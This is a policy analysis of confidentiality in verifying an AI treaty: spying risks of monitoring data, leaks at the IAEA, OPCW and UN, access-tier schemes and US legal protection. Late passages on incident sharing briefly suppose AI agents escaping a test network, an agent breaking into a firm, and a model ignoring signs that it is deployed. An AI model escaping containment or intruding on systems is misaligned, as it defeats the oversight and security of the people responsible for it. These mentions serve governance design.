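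### Better analysis helps the spy too

Daley's main argument, published in August 2026, is that progress in AI can make an agreement about AI harder to reach. Software that is good at finding a forbidden run in a mass of data will also be good at finding other things in it. A contributor also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data with the software available in five or ten years.

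Power readings that help verify compliance can also reveal a state's training activity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a tracker that detects training by following the drifting rhythm its repeated steps create in a whole site's power draw. On simulated data in which the operator hid nothing, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. If the secretariat stored those readings, anyone with access could use the same method to see when each run started, paused and stopped.

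Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears what its rival could infer from monitoring data supplies less of it, which leaves the rival less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. "A technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement," Daley writes.

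He considers the demand for proof as much political as technical. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, but each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

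The invented example supports part of Daley's argument. Suppose better software lets A extract more from the filtered report, so that X rises from 5.55 to 5.70. The two alternatives now add up to 10.07, and a deal that used to work fails even though B has changed nothing. A's improved chance of detecting a violation does not help, because detection was already good enough.

But better analysis could also let B send less. If A's software could raise the chance of detection using only national totals from 0.30 to 0.70, B's risk would rise to 0.34, just above its temptation of 0.33, and the totals would pass both tests without exposing any site. Better analysis of A's own satellite images would also help, because it needs no access to B. Daley acknowledges this benefit of remote sensing, but he doesn't measure whether it is growing faster than the danger of exposure. The loop is therefore plausible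 but not an established trend.

Daley's remedy is "filterability". It should be technically possible to separate the answer to "did this state comply?" from everything else in the data, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Daley builds on Vaynman (2021), who calls a similar property "demonstrable control" in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. For example, an instrument might have a fixed low resolution or an off switch. The monitored state also needs evidence that the instrument works that way, and the monitor may have to disclose methods it would rather keep to itself to provide that evidence.

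The evidence that anyone can build such filters for AI is thin. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He does not take it as proof that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state, which would repeat its questions and combine the answers with other intelligence. Suppose a filter reports only whether a declared training run is under way at a site, and does so once a week. After a year, the reader has 52 yes-or-no answers and knows to within a week when every long run began and ended. Daley therefore wants designers to test for leakage under repeated queries and to limit how long anyone keeps the data.

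An article in Lawfare is more optimistic, arguing that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. One side can run agreed code on its own data and show the other only the result, along with proof that the right code ran on the right data. Whether hardware and cryptography can do that is a technical question. Daley answers that even a sound proof does not settle how much remaining risk a government should accept, and it cannot make a government want to cooperate. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rivals any warning.

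### What a neutral body changes

A neutral body can ease the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that gets full access and reveals only whether the state complied. In the example, B would send its site records to the secretariat, and A would receive only the verdict. The chance of detection would stay at 0.95 and X would stay close to 5.5, so both conditions would hold comfortably.

For this to work, A must trust the body to report any cheating it finds, and B must trust it to keep A's spies out, which the UN failed to do in Iraq. The members would also have to accept findings without seeing the evidence. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied this problem with nuclear intelligence.

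Rival states have mostly preferred to inspect each other directly. In the treaties covered by Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 bilateral verification mechanisms and 53 per cent of multilateral ones. The remaining multilateral mechanisms are divided between bodies that the treaty created and outside bodies. These figures do not prove distrust, since two states may simply find a separate institution unnecessary, but they offer few precedents for a neutral inspector between two great powers.

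The benefit disappears if every member may read the store. A and every other member then see B's site records as if their own inspectors had collected them, so the second condition has to hold against the member that could do the most damage with the data. More readers also make a leak more likely. If each of 19 other members had an independent 3 per cent chance of leaking B's records in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97^19, or about 44 per cent.

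The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give full access only to the two strongest members, the United States and China. Its technical body would pass them all declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and it "does not filter or withhold information" from either. Each could then check the other's compliance for itself, but the two states with the most to fear from each other would lose the protection of a neutral body between them. Smaller members would hand their records to both.

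Pooling can still improve detection without requiring more data from any one contributor. If an exporter reports selling 50,000 chips to a country that declares only 30,000, the secretariat can spot a gap that neither government could see in its own records. The store could also hold evidence that no government has to hand over, as the test-ban network does. Satellite images of data centres are the nearest AI equivalent, though they would give a government without its own satellites a list of targets.

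## How well have international bodies kept sensitive data secret?

A neutral secretariat protects contributors only if it can keep their data secret, and existing bodies have a mixed record. Hackers have repeatedly broken into the office networks of UN organisations, and confidential IAEA reports on Iran reach journalists almost as soon as member states receive them. Proven thefts of the detailed records that nuclear inspectors collect are much rarer, although thefts by competent spies may never be proven.

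### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

The IAEA's agreement with Iran forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person other than its Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their work. Iran and the agency have each accused the other of obtaining or spreading secrets it had no right to.

On 31 May 2025, the IAEA told its members it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025), these included questions the inspectors intended to ask, and the agency did not explain how Iran got the documents. In its reply, which the IAEA circulated in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the finding slander and complained that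 it came without proof.

NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in response to a question that these were not simply Iranian papers that Israel had seized and given to the agency. He mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments, and dated the matter to "a few years ago". If he was describing what Iran held, some of it may have been intelligence about Iran that other governments had given the agency in confidence.

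In May 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that senior Iranian officials had circulated confidential IAEA documents among themselves between 2004 and 2006, while the agency was investigating possible weapons work. They used the documents to prepare cover stories and falsified a record. Some copies had handwritten notes in Persian, and several Iranian documents mention obtaining the IAEA files through "intelligence methods." David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told the newspaper that Iran could admit what the agency already knew and better hide the rest. The leak therefore harmed the inspections more than it harmed any state whose secrets were in the files.

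The documents came from an archive that Israeli intelligence took from Tehran in 2018, so Iran's main adversary helped choose what became public. It is unclear whether the agency's 2025 finding concerns the same papers, because "a few years ago" would be an unusual way to describe 2004.

Iran's accusation against the IAEA has much weaker support. In June 2025, Iran announced that its spies had taken a large set of documents from Israel. The semi-official Fars News Agency cited unnamed sources as saying the documents proved that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's classified correspondence to Israel. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes the first papers Iran released as largely the personal correspondence of Israel's former envoy to the agency. The Jerusalem Post found public records of IAEA head Rafael Grossi's visits to Israel and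 routine letters between him and the envoy. Nothing either outlet describes shows a transfer of Iranian secrets, though both outlets are Israeli.

The accusation grew more serious after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month. An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). Grossi called claims that his agency had helped Israel's attacks "lies" and said the bombed sites were already well known (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

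His second point is only a partial answer, because a site's location can be public while its layout is not. But Iran has produced no public evidence that the agency supplied either. During the bombing, Iran's nuclear chief wrote four letters of protest, which the agency reprinted in another *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In them he accuses Grossi of inaction and even complicity, but does not allege that Grossi handed over confidential data.

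Iran and the IAEA agree on the basic facts of one smaller incident. On 14 May 2025, inspectors visited Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and mistakenly took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna. The agency returned them twelve days later and expressed regret. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) maintains that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality occurred. Iran considered the inspectors' actions a breach of its safeguards agreement and barred both inspectors from future inspections. By then the United States had bombed Fordow, which must have made the removal of the pages look more suspicious.

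### Reports that reach the press

Iran has complained for much longer about leaks of the director general's reports. In 2005, it told the agency that Western media always had them before the board met. It also asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks against nuclear facilities". A report leaked around December 2020 showed that Iran planned to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Iran's ambassador threatened legal action, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

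The ambassador described the problem two months later in a letter reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The agency distributes its reports through a website for member states. According to the letter, more than 1,000 people could log in, including some former mission staff whose accounts were still active. If each of 1,000 readers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on a given report, a leak is more likely than not.

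The same thing happened on 13 November 2026, when the IAEA sent members a confidential report about Iran and two news agencies had seen it by the end of the day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) covered a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but not let the agency inspect. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story carried by Naharnet, quoted Iran's explanation for refusing to discuss resuming inspections.

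Two days later, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry blamed US and European pressure for repeated early leaks. He called them a "structural and intentional flaw" in the agency's management, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The early disclosure is established, but it is unclear who was responsible and whether the agency's management wanted it to happen.

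A leak of this kind often reveals little that would have stayed secret. The board released the September 2025 report, for example, eight days after its date. Leaking a report makes it public about a week early, so the leaker can influence the first headlines. Iran objects more fundamentally to the amount of detail that even authorised readers receive. It argues that its agreement allows the agency to publish only summaries, and only with Iran's consent, whereas the reports describe how its plants are built and give some quantities of nuclear material in grams.

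### Intrusions at other international bodies

The best-documented attempt to steal verification data targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. In April 2018, four officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car in a hotel car park beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. In the boot they had an antenna and other equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks at close range. Dutch military intelligence caught them on 13 April, before they got in, and the government expelled them.

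At the time, the OPCW was working on the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain, and on a suspected chemical attack at Douma in Syria. Russia had an interest in both cases. The officers also planned to travel to Switzerland, where the Spiez laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia insisted the trip was routine.

As an OPCW member, Russia was already entitled to much of what the organisation told governments. Even a member state may therefore try to steal what the access rules withhold from it. The plan to visit Spiez suggests that a state may also look for that information at an outside laboratory, so an AI secretariat that sent data to contractors would have to protect those copies too.

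The GRU also tried to place an officer inside the International Criminal Court, a separate treaty body in The Hague. In 2022, Dutch intelligence revealed that he had obtained an internship there under a false Brazilian identity. The Dutch authorities had turned him back at the airport. The court suffered a cyber intrusion in 2023, which it attributed to espionage, and reported another sophisticated attack in June 2025. It did not publicly name a culprit for either.

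The UN's ordinary office networks have been easier to break into. In 2019, hackers broke into dozens of servers at its offices in Geneva and Vienna, including some used by the human rights office. They exploited a flaw in SharePoint that Microsoft had fixed months earlier. The UN told staff to change their passwords but kept the breach secret until journalists at The New Humanitarian obtained an internal report in January 2020.

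In 2021, intruders entered UN systems with a stolen employee login, probably bought online. The account did not require two-factor authentication. The intruders remained active for about four months.

Several other known losses involved personal and administrative data. In 2012, hackers published nuclear experts' contact details taken from a disused IAEA server. In 2024, a criminal group stole personnel and procurement files from the UN Development Programme. In January 2025, the UN's civil aviation agency confirmed that someone had stolen about 42,000 records from job applications.

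None of these three thefts exposed a state's weapons programme. But an intelligence service can use a list of staff and experts to decide whom to approach, and an old server can remain a security risk long after work on it has ended.

### Two American databases

No international body holds anything very similar to a pooled store of AI monitoring data, but two US government systems share some of its features. One collected descriptions of weaknesses from thousands of private sites, and the other received company news before it was public.

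The first, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, belonged to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Owners of sites with dangerous chemicals used it to submit their inventories, assessments of how an attacker might strike, and security plans. CISA also collected personal details to check people with access to the sites against a list of suspected terrorists.

In January 2024, an intruder broke into an Ivanti device that provided remote access to the system and installed a tool for controlling the device. Days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

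CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any data or moved beyond the device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not reach the keys. But CISA could not rule out access, and in June it warned the companies and more than 100,000 people that their information might have been exposed. The programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, so sites had stopped submitting security plans six months before the break-in, but the old plans were still stored there.

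In the second case, hackers made money from stolen financial data. US companies file their financial results through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many first submit a test version to make sure the file works, and some include real, unpublished figures. In 2016, the hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR to read these test filings.

The SEC later accused a Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders of using at least 157 stolen earnings announcements to make $4.1 million, an average of about $26,000 per announcement. In one trade described by prosecutors, a company uploaded its results at 3.32 p.m. and the hackers had them six minutes later. A trader bought $2.4 million of the company's shares before it published the results at 4.02 p.m., and sold them by the next day for a profit of more than $270,000, or 11 per cent.

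The SEC discovered and fixed a security flaw in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have profited from the data stolen through it. The stolen figures were valuable for half an hour. Training-run records could stay valuable for months, from the end of a run until a product launch, which would give a thief far more time to trade on them.

### Which leaks could computer security have stopped?

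These cases involve four routes, and a single leak can combine two of them. For example, a diplomat who lawfully receives a report and gives it to a journalist to embarrass Iran is both passing on a member's data and leaking for political effect.

| Route | Cases | Would better computer security have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | UN offices, 2019 and 2021; EDGAR, 2016; the chemical-site database, 2024; the attempt on the OPCW, 2018 | Probably, in the UN and EDGAR cases. Encryption seems to have limited the damage in the chemical-site case. Dutch intelligence stopped the OPCW attempt. |
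| Insider | The Fordow pages, taken by mistake; the GRU officer's attempted internship | No. The pages were on paper, and the officer would have entered with a staff pass. |
| Member state passing on what it lawfully received | Probably some of the leaked IAEA reports on Iran | No, although closing old accounts would reduce the number of possible leakers. |
| Deliberate leak for political effect | Probably many of the same IAEA reports; internal OPCW papers on Douma | Only in part. It could restrict copying, but an authorised reader can still describe a document. |
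| Unknown | The IAEA documents that Iran obtained | Nobody outside can tell until the route is known. |

A member state can also collect data through the inspectors, as the CIA did in Iraq. Security at headquarters would not have prevented that, because the information was diverted before it reached headquarters.

For a store of AI monitoring data, the simplest measures would be to install security updates promptly, require a second proof of identity, encrypt files and delete old ones. These would make theft by criminals much harder, but would do little to stop a government that is authorized to read the data from using it against the contributor. Even against outside attacks, the OPCW had to rely on its host country's intelligence service, and a state that considered the host an adversary would find that less reassuring.

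### The thefts nobody knows about

Criminals who want a ransom usually announce what they have stolen, and people who leak for political effect need an audience. An intelligence service generally gains more by staying silent. The public record therefore understates the share of thefts committed by spies.

Iran's use of agency documents shows how much discovering a breach may depend on luck. The newspaper reported this at least sixteen years after the officials circulated the documents, and only because another intelligence service had raided the archive where Iran kept its copies. If Iran had destroyed the papers in 2006, the case might never have become known.

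Suppose five foreign services have each copied files from a secretariat, and each theft has a 20 per cent chance of eventually becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. A record with no known thefts is therefore only modest evidence of good security.

Member states may also eavesdrop on an international body's officials, which better database security would not prevent. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the US government had intercepted dozens of telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats.

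Still, the shortage of proven losses is some evidence of good security, because the IAEA has handled safeguards data for decades. In its 2025 reply to the agency, Iran drew on the agency's annual report to count 493 inspections in Iran during 2024 and 144 checks of the design of its facilities. Each could have produced material for a leak. Iran has a strong incentive to publicise a genuine loss, yet its firmest examples are reports that reached journalists and pages that were returned after twelve days. However, Iran might not know if another government had secretly copied its files.

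An AI secretariat with the IAEA's level of security could also suffer more thefts than the IAEA has, because its data would be easier to sell. Few criminals could sell an inspector's measurements of uranium, but traders and competing companies would pay for advance notice of a major AI launch.

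## Who should be able to see which data?

A body that holds sensitive data can use access tiers, levels of permission that set who may see which data. These tiers can limit how much a thief can copy through a stolen account and how much a government can misuse after receiving data from the secretariat. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has taken this idea furthest. Its inspectors go into ordinary chemical plants, whose owners have competitors in other member states.

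### How the OPCW sorts its files

The OPCW (2017) confidentiality policy, which revises rules from 1997, has three levels of classification. Whoever assigns a level has to weigh how much damage a leak could do and how much it could benefit a particular state or company.

| Level | Expected effect of a leak | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the treaty, a state or a company | Routine letters; general reports on verification |
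| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports; unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples and their analysis; site plans; lists of customers and what each bought |

The state that supplies information decides its level, so a member's declarations about its chemical plants can fall in any row. If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the director-general gives it a provisional level and consults the state. Staff classify what they write, normally no lower than the level of their most sensitive source.

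Some of the most sensitive material never reaches headquarters. A plant can keep its process diagrams and customer lists locked up on site, where inspectors read them during a visit.

A document's confidentiality level determines how carefully people must handle it, but not who may read it. Access depends on who needs the information, and the treaty settles part of this question in advance. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the secretariat to routinely give members the data they need to be sure that other members are complying. A state cannot prevent this by choosing a high level, which only requires recipients to guard the document more closely.

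The treaty also lists the data fields that members may see. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the rules for "Schedule 2" chemicals, which have legitimate uses but could also help make weapons. On request, any member can get a declared site's name, operator and address, the main activities of its plants, and the names of the chemicals involved. The site also declares each plant's production capacity, the amounts it handled over the year and what they were for, but the secretariat does not pass those fields on. If a site once made such chemicals for weapons, however, members can learn its capacity and how much it produced. The form in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) shows whoever fills it in which fields other states will see.

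This list discloses addresses and withholds quantities, which would be nearly the wrong way round for AI. Outsiders can already estimate how many chips a large country has, and the addresses of its smaller data centres could help an attacker.

Each job description in the OPCW secretariat specifies what confidential information the post requires, and seniority alone does not give anyone access. Access to Highly Protected material needs written authorisation case by case. The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see information about its territory. This gives the state time to object, although the treaty's confidentiality annex gives it no explicit veto. The secretariat records who opened each file and when, and refers to plants by code where it can so that a stolen page does not immediately identify the plant. Employees sign secrecy agreements that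 last until five years after they leave, but their treaty duty not to disclose secrets has no end date. A special commission handles disputes over breaches.

Information is easier to classify than to declassify. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied the information sets a limit, and lowering or removing it requires that state's written consent. Declassifying a document does not make it public. The director-general may publish general information about how the treaty is working, but needs a state's consent to publish anything it supplied, even if it is unclassified, as the OPCW (2008) explained in a handbook supplement for national officials.

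Sometimes the OPCW needs to show a confidential document to an outsider, such as the UN Security Council. If the state concerned has not agreed, the Executive Council or the full conference of member states has to decide. The director-general drafts the proposal, removes what the recipient does not need, and may suggest showing the document only on a screen during a meeting.

### What bank supervisors and security teams share

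The International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, has far fewer readers. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, when each country's supervisor knew its own banks' exposures but nobody could see them all together. In *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, Hsu (2023), then head of a US bank regulator, recalls a forerunner that American officials compiled. It was a simple table showing how much protection against defaults each bank had bought from each of several insurers. Hsu calls the totals "eye-opening". By 2023, the hub covered 30 large banks from 11 jurisdictions.

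Access to the hub's data depends on how much they reveal about a particular relationship. According to Tissot and Bese Goksu's *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, supervisors in the reporting countries share figures on what one named bank has lent to another. A few international institutions can receive figures on a bank's dealings with a whole country or industry, but only in a form that hides the bank's identity.

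Under the current rules, which the BIS publishes on its website, designated staff at the supervisory authorities in the banks' home countries receive the confidential reports. Designated staff at selected international institutions occasionally receive aggregated reports if all those authorities agree, but nobody else may have the data.

Access widened in stages. When the hub opened, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, restricted the reports to participating national supervisors (FSB (2013)). Rahmouni-Rousseau (2014) presented a plan to add central banks next, then international institutions. The participating countries also examined one another's confidentiality rules before joining. Tissot and Bese Goksu conclude that each step has to succeed before anyone decides on the next.

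Every supervisor in the hub has its own banks' secrets at stake, which probably discourages leaks. But a country without a large bank sees none of the data, even if the failure of a foreign bank would hurt it badly. A store of AI monitoring data on this model would be open only to the few countries with large developers. The hub also holds information about companies that do not report to it and whose supervisors may not be members. An AI store would likewise hold information about outside firms, such as one that another company's AI agent had broken into.

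Computer security teams use a much simpler system to share warnings. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of such teams, has four labels:

- Red information is for the individual recipients only.
- Amber information may go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. A stricter version excludes the clients.
- Green information may go to the wider community, but not through public channels.
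- Clear information may go to anyone.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender picks a label that sets how widely information can be shared, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely has to ask the sender. The labels include no rules on encryption or storage, and *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes them as meant for sensitive but unclassified information. They would work for a warning from one developer to another, but a list of data centre addresses needs stronger protection.

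### A scheme for AI data

An AI body could combine these approaches. Its members could agree in advance which fields each group of readers can see, as parties to the chemical treaty do. They could also appoint a technical panel of about fifteen outside experts, who would sign secrecy agreements and check the analysts' work. The table shows a hypothetical example. Information in the last column never enters the store, although inspectors may read some of it on site.

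| Data | Public | All members | Technical panel | Secretariat's analysts | Contributor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | World total, once a year | National totals | Chip counts for sites in dispute, under code names | Chip counts for all sites; weekly report from a sealed meter on whether each site is training | Position of each chip; the meter's detailed readings |
| Locations | Nothing | Country | Province, if a dispute turns on it | Addresses, for inspectors and a few key-holders only | Floor plans; cooling and network layout |
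| Training runs | Number of declared runs, once a year | Number of large runs by country, and whether each had approval | Size and length of disputed runs | Size and dates of every run, under code names | Activity logs, code and training data |
| Incidents | Yearly count and general lessons | The flaw and how to fix it, without names | Technical account, without names | Full report | Raw logs |
| Suspected breaches | The finding, after members have discussed it | The finding and the reasons for it | The evidence, under code names | Working files | Its own internal records |

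Suppose State A has declared 3,000 H100-equivalents at a site in the town of Northfield and reported that the chips only run finished models. The analysts know the site as K-22. From 2 March to 11 April, its sealed meter records training that State A has not declared. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in those 40 days, four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

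A second analyst repeats the check, and the secretariat then sends State A the evidence and gives it ten days to reply. State A answers that its chips were training hundreds of small models, which the rules permit. A key-holder gives the inspectors the address. They read the activity logs at Northfield to find out whether this was one large job or many small ones, and they take away only the answer, which is that it was one large job.

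| Reader | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| Analysts | K-22 has 3,000 H100-equivalents and trained from 2 March to 11 April without notice. Inspectors found a single job of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. |
| Technical panel | The same evidence under a new code name, with State A's reply |
| All members | State A carried out one unapproved run of between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, with the reasons for this finding |
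| Public | State A broke the limit on training runs once this year |

The OPCW has divided a finding about Syria in a similar way. In November 2020, its director-general sent the Executive Council a note numbered EC-95/HP/DG.3, in which "HP" presumably stands for Highly Protected. Four months later, a statement from the OPCW (2021) summarized the finding. Nineteen questions about Syria's declaration were still open. Syria had declared that it had never produced chemical weapons at one facility, but the evidence, including samples, indicated that it had.

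State A would have an obvious motive to declare the evidence too secret to pass on. An AI agreement would therefore need two rules that the OPCW already has. The first forbids a state to use confidentiality to conceal a violation. The second prevents a state from keeping a fact out of the inspectors' preliminary findings if the inspectors still consider it relevant after consulting the state.

Leaving out the address would do little to protect State A if it had only one site large enough for such a run. Members would know at once that the finding was about Northfield, and they would probably know which company was responsible. Tiers protect contributors best in countries with many similar sites.

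### Where the tiers could leak

Classification tiers do not stop a reader from combining harmless records into something sensitive. The OPCW's policy requires a new document to be classified at a higher level than its sources if it is more sensitive than they are. But each document is classified on its own, and a reader may remember the contents of several.

Suppose a panel member learns in one dispute that K-22 has 3,000 chips and in another that it is in a certain province. If public planning records show only one new 3-megawatt power connection there, the panel member can work out that K-22 is Northfield. The secretariat could prevent this by using a new code name for each dispute and rounding the chip counts. Analysts, however, need stable code names because they follow sites over time. Their supervisors could use the access logs to review everything each analyst had opened in the past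 year, instead of judging only one request at a time.

An analyst's nationality can also create a conflict of interest. An honest analyst from State B, State A's main rival, may still have family in State B or hope for a government job there later. The secretariat could bar State B's nationals from seeing State A's files, but State B would then have less reason to believe a finding that cleared State A.

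Pairing analysts from different countries would make it harder for either to hide a violation, but two people could then leak the file instead of one. The extra risk is probably worth taking for decisions that require judgement, such as whether a pattern of power use indicates training. Looking up an address requires no judgement, so a few key-holders from countries that neither rival distrusts can keep doing it. A 30-day notice period like the OPCW's would let State A raise doubts about a particular analyst. But if State A objected to everyone from State B, State B would probably do the same, and the secretariat could lose many of its best-informed staff.

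An analyst might also leave for a job with a developer. The date a competitor's latest training run ended would lose most of its value within about a year, so banning such moves for that long would solve much of the problem. But the address of a hidden data centre could stay useful for decades, long after a five-year secrecy agreement had expired.

### Overuse of secrecy and slow warnings

A contributor loses almost nothing by classifying a record too highly, but may harm its own companies by classifying it too low. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) reports that members had sent 2,338 documents through the organisation's encrypted system since 2014, and that only 14.8 per cent were unclassified. This does not prove that states classify too much, because most of the documents were declarations, which contain real business information, and states have more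 reason to use an encrypted system for secrets than for routine letters.

A fixed list of fields for each tier reduces the damage from over-classification, because members receive the same fields whatever level the contributor chooses. The analysts would still lose time on unnecessary precautions, and outside researchers might never see old records that could no longer hurt anyone. Expiry dates on access restrictions would help with both problems, though restrictions on addresses would not need one. For example, a training-run record could become available to the next group of readers 18 months after the run ended, unless the contributor gave a reason to withhold it.

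Urgent warnings are harder to share, because the OPCW's rules and the traffic-light labels both make sharing depend on the consent of whoever supplied the information. Suppose a developer reports on Monday that a common configuration error lets AI agents out of a test network. The secretariat asks the developer for permission to warn others, then the developer's government, then the firm that the agent broke into. If each takes a day to answer, other developers won't hear about the error until Thursday.

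The secretariat could get consent in advance instead. Each incident report could come with a separate page that describes the flaw and the fix without names. The secretariat could send this page to all developers immediately with a green label. The page should be a separate document because, under the OPCW's marking rules, a report with a confidential annex takes on the annex's level. If the developer left the page blank, the director-general could write it and release it after a few hours' notice. States would probably accept this power only for dangers that could hurt others within days.

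Some flaws have no quick fix, such as a model's tendency to ignore signs that it is acting in the real world. For these, the secretariat might do better to send a red-label warning only to the companies that build or run the model, and accept that others will learn of the problem later.

### Members with few sources of their own

A government with satellites and a large intelligence service can add a lot to the information in the members' column. It may be able to work out where in State A the unapproved run took place and who owns the building. A poorer member has only the finding and the reasons that came with it. Equal access, as in the test-ban network, would reduce this gap but expose the contributors.

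Formal access also does little for a government without the staff to use it. By April 2025, 67 of the OPCW's 193 members had registered for its encrypted exchange system, which had 124 active users. About five of these users (4.0 per cent) were from African states, and about forty (32.2 per cent) were from Western European and allied states. These figures are only a rough sign of capacity, because members can choose to exchange documents in other ways.

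The secretariat could explain its findings in enough detail for a non-specialist official to question them, and send its answer to any one member's question to all the others. If governments had to pay for their own experts on the technical panel, most seats would go to countries that already had good intelligence. A common budget could instead pay for experts nominated by members with little intelligence of their own. These experts would not be allowed to take the evidence home, but they could tell their governments whether it supported the secretariat's findings.

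## What legal protection would developers and states have?

Access tiers limit who may open a record, but contributors also need to know what legal protection they have if someone breaks the rules. That protection changes each time the record moves. Suppose Company B, an American AI developer, has finished a three-month training run on 100,000 chips and must report the number of chips, the dates and the total FLOP. The record goes from the company's server to the US government, then to the secretariat of an international body, and parts of it go to other member states.

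| Who holds the file | What protects it | What Company B can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Company B | Trade-secret law; contracts with staff and suppliers | Sue the leaker and any competitor that knowingly used the file |
| US government | A secrecy statute, if Congress passes one for AI | Sue the government, if the statute allows it |
| Secretariat | The treaty; staff secrecy agreements; immunity from search | Ask the US government to complain |
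| Another member state | The treaty; that state's own law | Ask the US government to complain; perhaps sue in that state's courts |

### In American hands

The United States has no federal statute on AI monitoring data, although California exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests. The closest federal model is the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, defines "confidential business information" as trade secrets and other privileged and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from an American person or company, through the US government, or from an inspection on American soil. Examples include plant designs, operating methods, and anything that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses.

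An AI version might list chip counts, training methods and the dates of training runs. A broad definition would help Company B, because the end date of a run is commercial information even if it is too simple to count as a trade secret.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has fixed in advance which fields on its forms count as confidential, so companies do not have to argue for every item. For the most tightly controlled chemicals, nearly all the fields are confidential. To protect information in any other field, a company must explain in a cover letter how disclosure would hurt it competitively. During an inspection, the company has to point out its secrets to the American officials who accompany the inspectors. If those officials agree that something is irrelevant to the inspection, the company may cover it.

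The public cannot get this information through a freedom-of-information request, and an official who deliberately leaks it faces up to five years in prison. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires the government to give the OPCW and other member states what the treaty entitles them to, and the company cannot veto this. Under the U.S. Code, a congressional committee can get the information if its chair or most senior minority member asks in writing, and other federal agencies can get it to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law". The government can also publish it in the national interest. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing first, but it can skip the notice for reasons of national security or law enforcement.

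An AI developer would probably worry most about the words "any other law", because a file it supplied under an arms control treaty could end up with officials building an antitrust case against it. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) describes a stricter rule in Germany, where authorities may use such data only for the purpose for which they received it.

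American law also lets a company sue its own government for compensation if an OPCW employee takes or reveals the company's secrets, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice, during which American diplomats seek redress. In court, the company must first present evidence that would be enough to support its claim if nobody rebutted it. The government then has to disprove the claim.

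The court considers, among other things, whether the technology has appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. This test suits a chemical process better than a training run. If a competitor brings its own launch forward, it may have read Company B's file or guessed the date from Company B's earlier launches.

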